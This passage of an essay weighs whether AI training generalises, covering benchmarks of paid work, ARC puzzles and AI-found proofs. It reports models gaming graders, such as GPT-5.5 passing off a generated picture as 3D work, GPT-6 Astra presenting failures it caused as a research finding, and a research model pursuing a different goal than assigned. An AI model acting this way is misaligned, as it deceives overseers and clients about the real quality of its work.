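This is the best argument that coverage can keep growing without efficient learning in the model. Waymo handles new difficulties in a similar way, with engineers noticing a failure, collecting examples and sending out an update. But much of the general intelligence in this system belongs to the people who decide which skill is missing and what counts as doing it well. Sceptics compare the effort to the expert systems of the 1980s, with specialists supplying examples instead of rules. The comparison is only partly fair, because a trained model can often handle cases between its examples,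 while Cyc's staff had to keep adding knowledge for each new customer.

Whether the pipeline speeds up depends on how much of it AI can run. In 2025, Redwood Research expected that models would help people build mediocre environments well before models could build good ones alone. It therefore predicted gradual gains instead of a sudden jump, and argued that steady improvement in environments was already part of the existing trend. It guessed, over a year ago, that building a new class of good environments takes human engineers a few days, and that models might be reliable enough at jobs of that length about three years later.

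### Work that nobody can replay

Training on a task requires attempts that can be repeated as well as answers that can be checked. Patel raised this objection about court cases and elections, and in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he uses it to explain why models had improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming. A developer can easily check whether an agent bought the right item on Amazon, but can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout because Amazon will detect and block them. For a programming task, the developer can make a thousand copies of the code.

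Patel expected faster progress once AI could build accurate copies of websites and applications by itself. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model has since scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. The improvement fits Patel's expectation, but the scores don't show how much of it came from training on copied software.

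Nobody can copy a courtroom or an election in the same way. Suppose one legal strategy wins 55 percent of comparable cases and another wins 50 percent. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed with each strategy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.55 - 0.5)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

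That is over 3,000 cases for a single choice, and each case may take a year or more. For a new business, the market may also have changed before the founder can try again.

Human lawyers don't have thousands of comparable cases either. They learn by reading judgments, listening to colleagues' criticism and working out why an argument failed. Developers can imitate part of this by paying experienced lawyers to mark a model's briefs, which gives a score within hours. The model then learns to write briefs that experienced lawyers approve of. This probably helps to win cases, but the model can't use the marks to learn anything the lawyers don't know about persuading judges.

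Reed thinks more is missing than repetition. The internet contains programmers' work itself, as code, but for most other jobs it has descriptions and advice and few records of someone doing the work. Reed suggests imagining how well models would program if the internet had never existed, and guesses that creating the missing material would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. Some information doesn't exist yet, because people show what they want only when someone offers it to them. He concludes that AI companies will have to put models to work throughout the economy to get it.

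The argument is strong against the idea that a company could prepare a model for everything in-house, but weaker against the pipeline, which already includes customers. A company whose model is useful for routine work can collect records of less routine work from its customers, if they agree to share them.

### One bit per attempt

Long tasks also give the model little to learn from. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result gives it at most

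$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, and only 0.14 at the 2 percent pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept.

An attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, so the model gets less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For jobs that take a person an hour or two, Ord estimates that an attempt may need a million tokens, or a millionth of a bit per token. By comparison, learning to predict text provides about 3 bits per token, even late in training. A task that lasts a month would be worse still, and Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman's point that learning one bit per month is slow progress.

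These are upper limits on the information a model could receive. Ord notes that partial marks can provide more than one bit, and that a bit showing whether the work succeeded may be far more useful than a bit from a careless internet comment. He tentatively concludes that this kind of training makes models highly skilled in the areas developers choose but adds little elsewhere, whereas learning from text improved models at thousands of things nobody had planned for.

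In the middle case above, two million tasks with 500 attempts each would provide at most a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. The significance of that amount is hard to judge. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 received around 30 trillion bits from text, 30,000 times as much. But a billion bits is more than a person gets from the 200 million tokens they hear and read by adulthood, which come to 600 million bits at 3 bits a token. A billion well-chosen bits might therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, especially since the model has already learned from text and mainly needs to select among things it can do. The experiments on varied training suggest that some of the benefit would extend beyond the practised tasks.

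### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks compare models' work with that of professionals, and they give very different results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 well-paid knowledge occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

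The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The researchers chose projects whose results a person could judge by looking or listening, so most involve design, video, audio or 3D models. One required a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours per project. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the average price at $600.

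Human graders on both benchmarks compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the most comparable figure is the share of tasks on which the AI's work is at least as good:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
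| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Highest score reported | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The GDPval figures are old by the field's standards, and current models may score considerably higher. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not include a GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026).

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best result of 2.5 percent in October 2025. Nine months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Some reports, including 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), give 16.1 percent because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects.

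Part of the rise came from a better harness. In the first tests, models had one hour and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate AI critic that sent unsatisfactory work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the usual limit. If every attempt cost the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than the average client had paid a freelancer. The figure would be lower if some attempts stopped early.

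GPT-5.2 did well on one benchmark and badly on the other, so the use of newer models can't explain the gap between them. Brand and Burnham suggested that the Remote Labor Index's longer projects were one reason, but the Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the index's projects that had taken people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly.

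The kind of output probably matters most. GDPval tasks are mainly research and writing, which resemble the text and office exercises that models trained on. Remote Labor Index projects require a model to operate visual software and judge how the result looks or sounds, and models are generally weaker at this. We would expect this pattern if models do better on tasks that their training covered, although neither benchmark shows what any model trained on.

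GDPval also makes office work easier than it usually is. Its instructions and files contain only what the task requires, whereas an employee has to find that material among many irrelevant documents. About 5 percent of its tasks ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. Presentation may also influence the graders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best early results and stood out for formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on expertise and accuracy.

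The Remote Labor Index tests more realistic work but covers a narrower range of it. The index largely leaves out accounting, legal advice and administration because graders had to be able to see or hear the result. Its 15.8 percent score is therefore a poor estimate of how much remote work AI can do. The two scores are better evidence of how unevenly models perform across kinds of work.

### When the score and the work come apart

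In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A grader who looked only at the picture would have approved the submission.

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about such tricks more than any other quality problem. A model fixing a bug may search for the published solution or look for the fix in later versions of the code. Models had become better at avoiding this over the previous year, but suppliers still needed many rounds of testing to close the loopholes in a grader. Ordinary weaknesses in scoring matter too. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software.

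The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. The researchers adjusted the judge until it matched human decisions on older models, then used it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent, so people must have rejected at least 65 percent of the projects the judge approved. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share was at least 56 percent.

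A developer who trained a model against this judge would mostly reward work that clients would refuse. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can still track progress. But for design and other work that a program can't easily check, exercises need human graders, which makes hundreds of attempts at each task very expensive. The $7.1 billion estimate leaves out this cost.

### Tasks and projects

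Even a model that scores reliably on every task on the list might not be able to do the job. Newman argues that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. Someone has to decide which tasks are worth doing, notice when the plan no longer suits the goal, and keep the parts consistent with each other. Task lists seldom include this work, so a developer could train a model on every listed task without giving it any practice at this work.

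GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out this part of work. The model gets one complete set of instructions and is graded on one set of results, and it can't ask the client questions or respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham conclude that models with high scores would change how people work without fully automating their jobs, because employees would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

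Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning research, running a pilot experiment and designing graphics. Models had to find their own context and use the organization's tools. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case.

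The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Training probably covered each step of running an experiment, but GPT-6 Astra didn't connect the failed runs with the limit it had set earlier.

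In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two newer models also fell short of the employee standard. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average score could stay low while models take over more of Epoch's work.

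## The ARC puzzles, a test built to defeat preparation

Epoch tested models on ordinary office tasks, many of which resemble something in their training. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that nothing in a model's training would closely resemble them. He released them in 2019 with his definition of intelligence, and in June 2024 he described them to Patel as a kind of machine IQ test that resists memorization. If training on very many tasks can't make up for slow learning, models should fail at these puzzles.

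### A new rule in every puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid of each pair might contain green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, the closed outlines have yellow interiors and nothing else has changed. Most people would see what to do within seconds, even if the new grid contained shapes that weren't in the examples.

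The rules rely only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which four-year-olds already have. Chollet told Patel that models could solve ARC puzzles after training on slight variations of them, so they could read the grids but had difficulty finding a new rule each time.

Not everyone finds the puzzles easy. Chollet said average people scored about 85 percent, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76 percent on the practice puzzles and 64 percent on the public test set. Ten workers tried each puzzle, and 99 percent of the public test puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

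ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and holds others back. Its "semi-private" puzzles are unpublished, but testing a commercial model on them means sending them to the developer's computers. In the prize contest, teams instead submit programs that run offline, so a fully private set of puzzles never leaves the organizers' control. In 2025 ARC Prize released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, which kept the format but used rules that are harder for AI. It included only puzzles that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer.

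These precautions hide the individual puzzles but not the kind of puzzle. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the practice puzzles for the first version contain every concept needed for its test puzzles. A test puzzle therefore only combines familiar concepts in a new way, and a computer can generate millions of such combinations.

### Practising beforehand and adapting on the spot

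Chollet expected someone to try preparing a model for ARC. He told Patel that developers could write hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles by hand and use a program to turn them into hundreds of millions of variations. Some would overlap with the test, and a model trained on them could score very highly. He regarded this as brute force and said that "with enough scale, you can always cheat".

The leading system at the time, by Jack Cole, scored 35 percent with only 240 million parameters after training on millions of generated puzzles. It also used test-time fine-tuning, which means training a temporary copy of the model on each puzzle's demonstrations before solving it. Such systems usually add variants of the demonstrations, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours. According to Chollet, the score fell to 1 or 2 percent without test-time fine-tuning, so practice on millions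 of similar puzzles was nearly useless by itself.

Test-time fine-tuning changes the weights, so it isn't in-session learning. It is closer to efficient training, because the model gains a narrow skill from a handful of examples. But such quick training may be possible only because of the generated puzzles.

A system can also adapt without changing any weights, because it can check its attempts against the demonstrations. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one such system, built by the company Poetiq. It has a language model write a program for the puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs. Few tasks outside programming and mathematics can be checked this easily.

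Generated puzzles aren't essential for a moderate score. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using the practice puzzles and the demonstrations from the test puzzles but no large stock of generated ones. It scored 44 percent on the first ARC and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program, guided by some hand-written core knowledge, searches for short rules that reproduce the demonstrations. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 test. Neither system came close to the best scores of 2026, but both solved some ARC puzzles by fitting each one directly.

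### From 0 to 91 percent

The best-known results on the two grid versions show how quickly the scores rose:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| June 2024 | Jack Cole's system | 35% | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | |
| 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | | 54% |
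| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | | 91.25% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because contest entries face a different hidden set of puzzles and tight limits on computing. Commercial systems can cost far more to run. In its December 2025 results, ARC Prize put the cost at $2.20 a puzzle for Opus 4.5 and $30 for Poetiq's system.

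The o3 result surprised Chollet. In June 2024 he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year. Six months later, o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

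OpenAI trained o3 on 75 percent of the public practice puzzles, which ARC Prize had published for that purpose. OpenAI said these puzzles made up a tiny fraction of the training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) tested the model on 100 unpublished puzzles, so o3 couldn't have memorized their answers from the practice set. But ARC Prize did not test a version of o3 trained without the practice puzzles, so its results don't show how much they helped.

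The contest shows the methods more clearly, because winners have to release their code. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the 2025 winner, NVARC, as a combination of Chollet's two routes. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, started from a 2024 entry that used test-time training and added a large amount of generated practice material. NVARC scored 24.03 percent, and the runner-up, a model that repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 16.53 percent.

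The results of 4 December 2026 were far higher. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent. Three other teams passed 85 percent, the ARC Prize threshold for the grand prize. All the winning programs are open source and run offline, so none needed a commercial model during the test. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not describe how Chen trained the winning system. We can't tell from the score alone how much generated puzzles contributed.

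Another result from the same contest suggests that a model can get a respectable score without training on internet text. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, well above the 7 percent for Vakde's small transformer.

### Games without instructions

By the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the grid puzzles were becoming less useful for distinguishing people from machines. The new version consists of 135 small games, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*. Of these, 25 are public and 110 are hidden.

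*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the player receives at each step: a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told the rules, the goal or what the colours represent. A player might press a key and see a small block move, later find that touching a striped square turns the block red, and eventually realize that a level ends when the block matches a door. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

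A grid puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at once, whereas in these games the player has to decide what to try. The score compares the number of actions on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100 percent requires finishing every level of every game with no more actions than the baseline. Most people don't manage that, and OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

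Every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that two newer models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize studied 160 of the two models' games, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed the low scores to recurring reasoning errors. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent.

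ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, this comparison covers the levels Astra completed with the second harness, where it used an average of 51.7 percent fewer moves per level.

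ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. With the standard harness, more reasoning made Astra cheaper to run, because better planning meant fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model. It scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7 percent for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

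### What the harness throws away

OpenAI had raised the harness problem before GPT-6 came out. Its staff were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

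First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again before each move. Second, the harness dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the history could hold only about 42 screens.

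OpenAI kept the reasoning instead, and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarizes the history when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and both are standard in OpenAI's products.

Later results show a similar effect for other models:

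| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The estimate for Sol comes from a published scorecard quoted by intenex, a Hacker News commenter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but its figures for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match those from the runs that kept the reasoning.

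OpenAI's launch publicity spread Astra's score of 99.9 percent widely, often next to Sol's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the headline goes too far, because the new model mattered more than the harness, though both mattered. Moving from Sol to Astra adds about 55 points with the standard harness and about 70 with the other, while changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

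The standard harness is suitable for comparing developers' models because it gives them all the same limited memory, and Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on it. The other harness is better for measuring how well a model can learn a new game, since a person would also play badly if they lost every thought after each move and kept only some notes.

Some harnesses provide more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built one that instructs a model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan moves with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, although it got a second try, at a stronger setting, on games where it had first scored below 80. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99 percent. The weights were unchanged, so these models already had most of the skills they needed but lacked a good procedure,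 which people supplied. Astra apparently worked out a similar procedure by itself.

Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for papers in the 2026 contest with a related approach, which gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Tufa Labs won the contest for playing the games, with a score of 72.56 percent.

### The conditions Chollet set

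In 2024, Patel asked Chollet what would change his mind about language models. Chollet said he wanted to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model met a truly novel task and adapted to it on the fly. Asked whether a score of 80 percent on ARC would mean that models were on track for AGI, he replied "quite possibly, yes", as long as the model's training had not included information explicitly meant to anticipate the test.

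Models have met the first condition, as far as ARC can measure it. Astra plays hidden games well without instructions and with its weights unchanged. By late 2026, models from three companies had scored above 97 percent. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the second condition holds. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could include any amount of practice on similar games.

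Developers appear to have trained models on the older puzzles. ARC files represent colours as digits, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) summarizes ARC Prize's finding that models used the right colours even when the prompt didn't say which digit stood for which colour. A model could have learned this code from public ARC puzzles, solutions or discussions without seeing any hidden answer, but the format was still no longer new to it.

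Buntz reports that ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, called Astra's result a step-function change in what leading models can do. ARC Prize also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small worlds with fixed rules and no chance events. It still defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

Chollet said in 2024 that ARC was imperfect and that brute force might beat it, which weakens the charge that ARC Prize moved the goalposts. His failed prediction is a stronger criticism. He told Patel that a language model facing something truly novel, such as an ARC puzzle, "will fail". Within about two years, models were solving nearly all of the puzzles, while developers continued to train on ever larger amounts of data. His definition of intelligence may still be a good one, but ARC was a poor guide to where training on more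 data would stop working.

### Practice, adaptation, or both

One reading is that models now adapt to new situations much as people do. The hidden games support this, because a model can't recall the rules of a game it has never seen. Astra's efficiency does too, since it usually needed fewer moves than a person, while a program that tried stored solutions one after another would waste moves. Outside ARC, OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The original game was probably in that data, though, so the sequel was only partly new.

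The other reading is that developers have trained their models on this kind of game. The public games show what the hidden ones look like and how they work, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games as practice environments, as others did with grid puzzles. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as the harness preserved its earlier work. This fits the second reading well, because someone who plays an unfamiliar game well with little deliberation has usually played many like it. But it isn't conclusive, because a generally capable model might also find these games easy.

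A high score on one version of ARC also doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent on the puzzles and 72.44 percent on the games. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn quickly, two models with such similar scores on it shouldn't differ so much on the games. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap. The rest could come from practice with interactive tasks or from better handling of long sessions.

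Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. About five years passed between the release of the first ARC and o3's result. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2 percent on it. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months. We would expect this whether models were becoming better at learning in general or companies were becoming faster at building practice material for each new test.

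Most plausibly, the model had practised similar games and also adapted to the hidden one. The regression experiment suggests the two are compatible, because a transformer trained on enough different tasks could fit new ones. A developer who trains a model on thousands of games with unstated rules may likewise teach it to explore, test a guess and revise it. Chollet would object that the developer had anticipated the test. For practical purposes, it matters more how different a new game can be from the practised ones before the skill stops working.

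Gary Marcus's doubts about tests under controlled conditions apply to ARC-AGI-3, which is unusually well controlled. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the screen shows the consequences at once, and nobody is trying to mislead the player. Epoch's test of office work gives his doubts some support. GPT-6 Astra inferred the rules of nearly every hidden game, but in Epoch's test it did not notice that its own output limit had spoiled its experiment. Noticing this required the same skill as the games, working out how an unfamiliar system behaves.

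The ARC results are still meaningful despite Marcus's argument. In two years, models went from failing at small puzzles with unfamiliar rules to playing unfamiliar games with fewer moves than most people. That is evidence against the claim that they can only retrieve stored solutions. But neither Astra's score nor the contest results can show whether models have a broad ability to learn or only an ability to learn ARC-like games.

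The first scores on a new kind of test are more informative than later ones, because developers haven't had time to practise for it. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1 percent, though they understated the models' ability because the harness discarded the models' reasoning. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones. A high score in its first week, with a harness that lets models remember their work, would be much stronger evidence of general learning than another perfect score six months later.

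## Mathematical proofs that nobody had found before

Developers can prepare a model for a new ARC game by generating thousands of similar ones. They can also train it on hundreds of thousands of solved mathematics problems, but they can't include solutions that nobody has found. Open problems therefore test whether a broadly trained model can produce something that no training text contains. AI systems solved many of them in 2026. Two unusually well-documented cases from that autumn are an algorithm that overturned two basic assumptions in computer science and a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers.

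### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three that add up to zero, such as −9, 2 and 7. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two markers inwards from the ends to look for a pair that cancels it. That takes about $n$ steps per number, or $n^2$ altogether. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of junctions on a map with $n$ junctions. The textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps.

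Decades of work had barely improved on these. Many researchers came to assume that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and they used the two assumptions to explain why other problems seemed hard. They did this with *reductions*, which turn one problem into another. If 3SUM reduces to some problem B, a fast method for B gives a fast method for 3SUM, so if 3SUM has no fast method, neither does B.

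Both assumptions are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that solve 3SUM in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps and APSP in about $n^{2.9995}$. The gain has no practical use yet. For 3SUM, it saves about 1 percent of the work on a list of a million numbers and would halve the work only on a list of roughly $10^{376}$, even ignoring the algorithm's enormous overhead. But the assumptions ruled out any gain of this kind, and the argument that many other problems are hard depended on them.

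Claude, Anthropic's model, found the central algorithm. Both problems reduce to computing part of the product of two tables of numbers, one with $N$ rows and only $D$ columns, the other with $D$ rows and $N$ columns. The full product has $N^2$ entries, but only a fraction of them are needed, say $N^2/\sqrt{D}$. Computing each needed entry separately takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps, and computing the whole product with a fast method takes slightly more than $N^2$. The new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, fewer than the $N^2$ needed just to write down the whole product.

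The main techniques are more than forty years old. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and how to repeat the method on tables made of smaller tables. Arnold Schönhage later found an identity that computes two small products at once with ten multiplications, and Don Coppersmith applied it repeatedly to long, thin tables. Such methods branch like a tree, with the multiplications at the tips. The new step is to skip every branch that no needed entry depends on. With Schönhage's identity, the needed entries share most of their branches, so this skips a large part of the tree. It would not work well with most fast methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind of pruning with other identities and failed.

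Claude found this algorithm without being asked for it. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in cryptography. The employee had told it to verify and improve some constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard, but the model attacked the hardness assumption instead. It broke a version of the assumption about typical cases and then the full version, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. That is roughly 12 million words, about as many as a person would hear and read in a year at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour.

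Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They worked to understand it, simplified it, and replaced Claude's reduction with published ones. They also built a version that answers queries one at a time and worked out the consequences for many other problems. An internal Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify step by step. Their paper came out in October, and another, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month.

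### Yes-or-no questions about random bits

An ordinary computer answering a question about a long string of 0s and 1s reads one bit at a time. A quantum computer can spread a single look over many positions. When the string has a hidden pattern, such as a repeating cycle, a quantum computer can answer with exponentially fewer looks. In the late 2000s, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether its advantage can be as large on random strings, which almost never have such a pattern.

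They turned this into a question about polynomials. After $T$ looks, the chance that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, with a degree $d$ of at most $2T$ and values between 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one if it can estimate the polynomial's value from a few bits. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that

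$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(f) \ge \left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^{C}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the polynomial $f$, a measure of how much its value varies, and $C$ is a fixed number. In other words, if the value varies a lot and the degree is low, at least one bit must matter noticeably, however long the string is.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

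Bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, and no other bit exceeds 0.02. Reading bit 4 alone removes 86 percent of the variance. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the value hardly varies. If the conjecture holds, that bit always has enough influence for the number of bits read to grow only as a fixed power of $T$.

A majority vote shows why this isn't obvious. With a million voters, the result can easily go either way, but a single vote almost never decides it. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because a majority vote needs a polynomial of very high degree. The hard part was proving that no low-degree polynomial can spread influence so thinly across its variables.

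The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system, which produced a complete proof on the third day. The proof passed Lean's checks. The system then worked on related problems and improved the result twice while doing so. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the effort. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Halverson also checked the proof and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version.

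The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August, read the proof and wrote a shorter explanation for experts. They told PSI that the proof extends several lines of earlier work and that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way".

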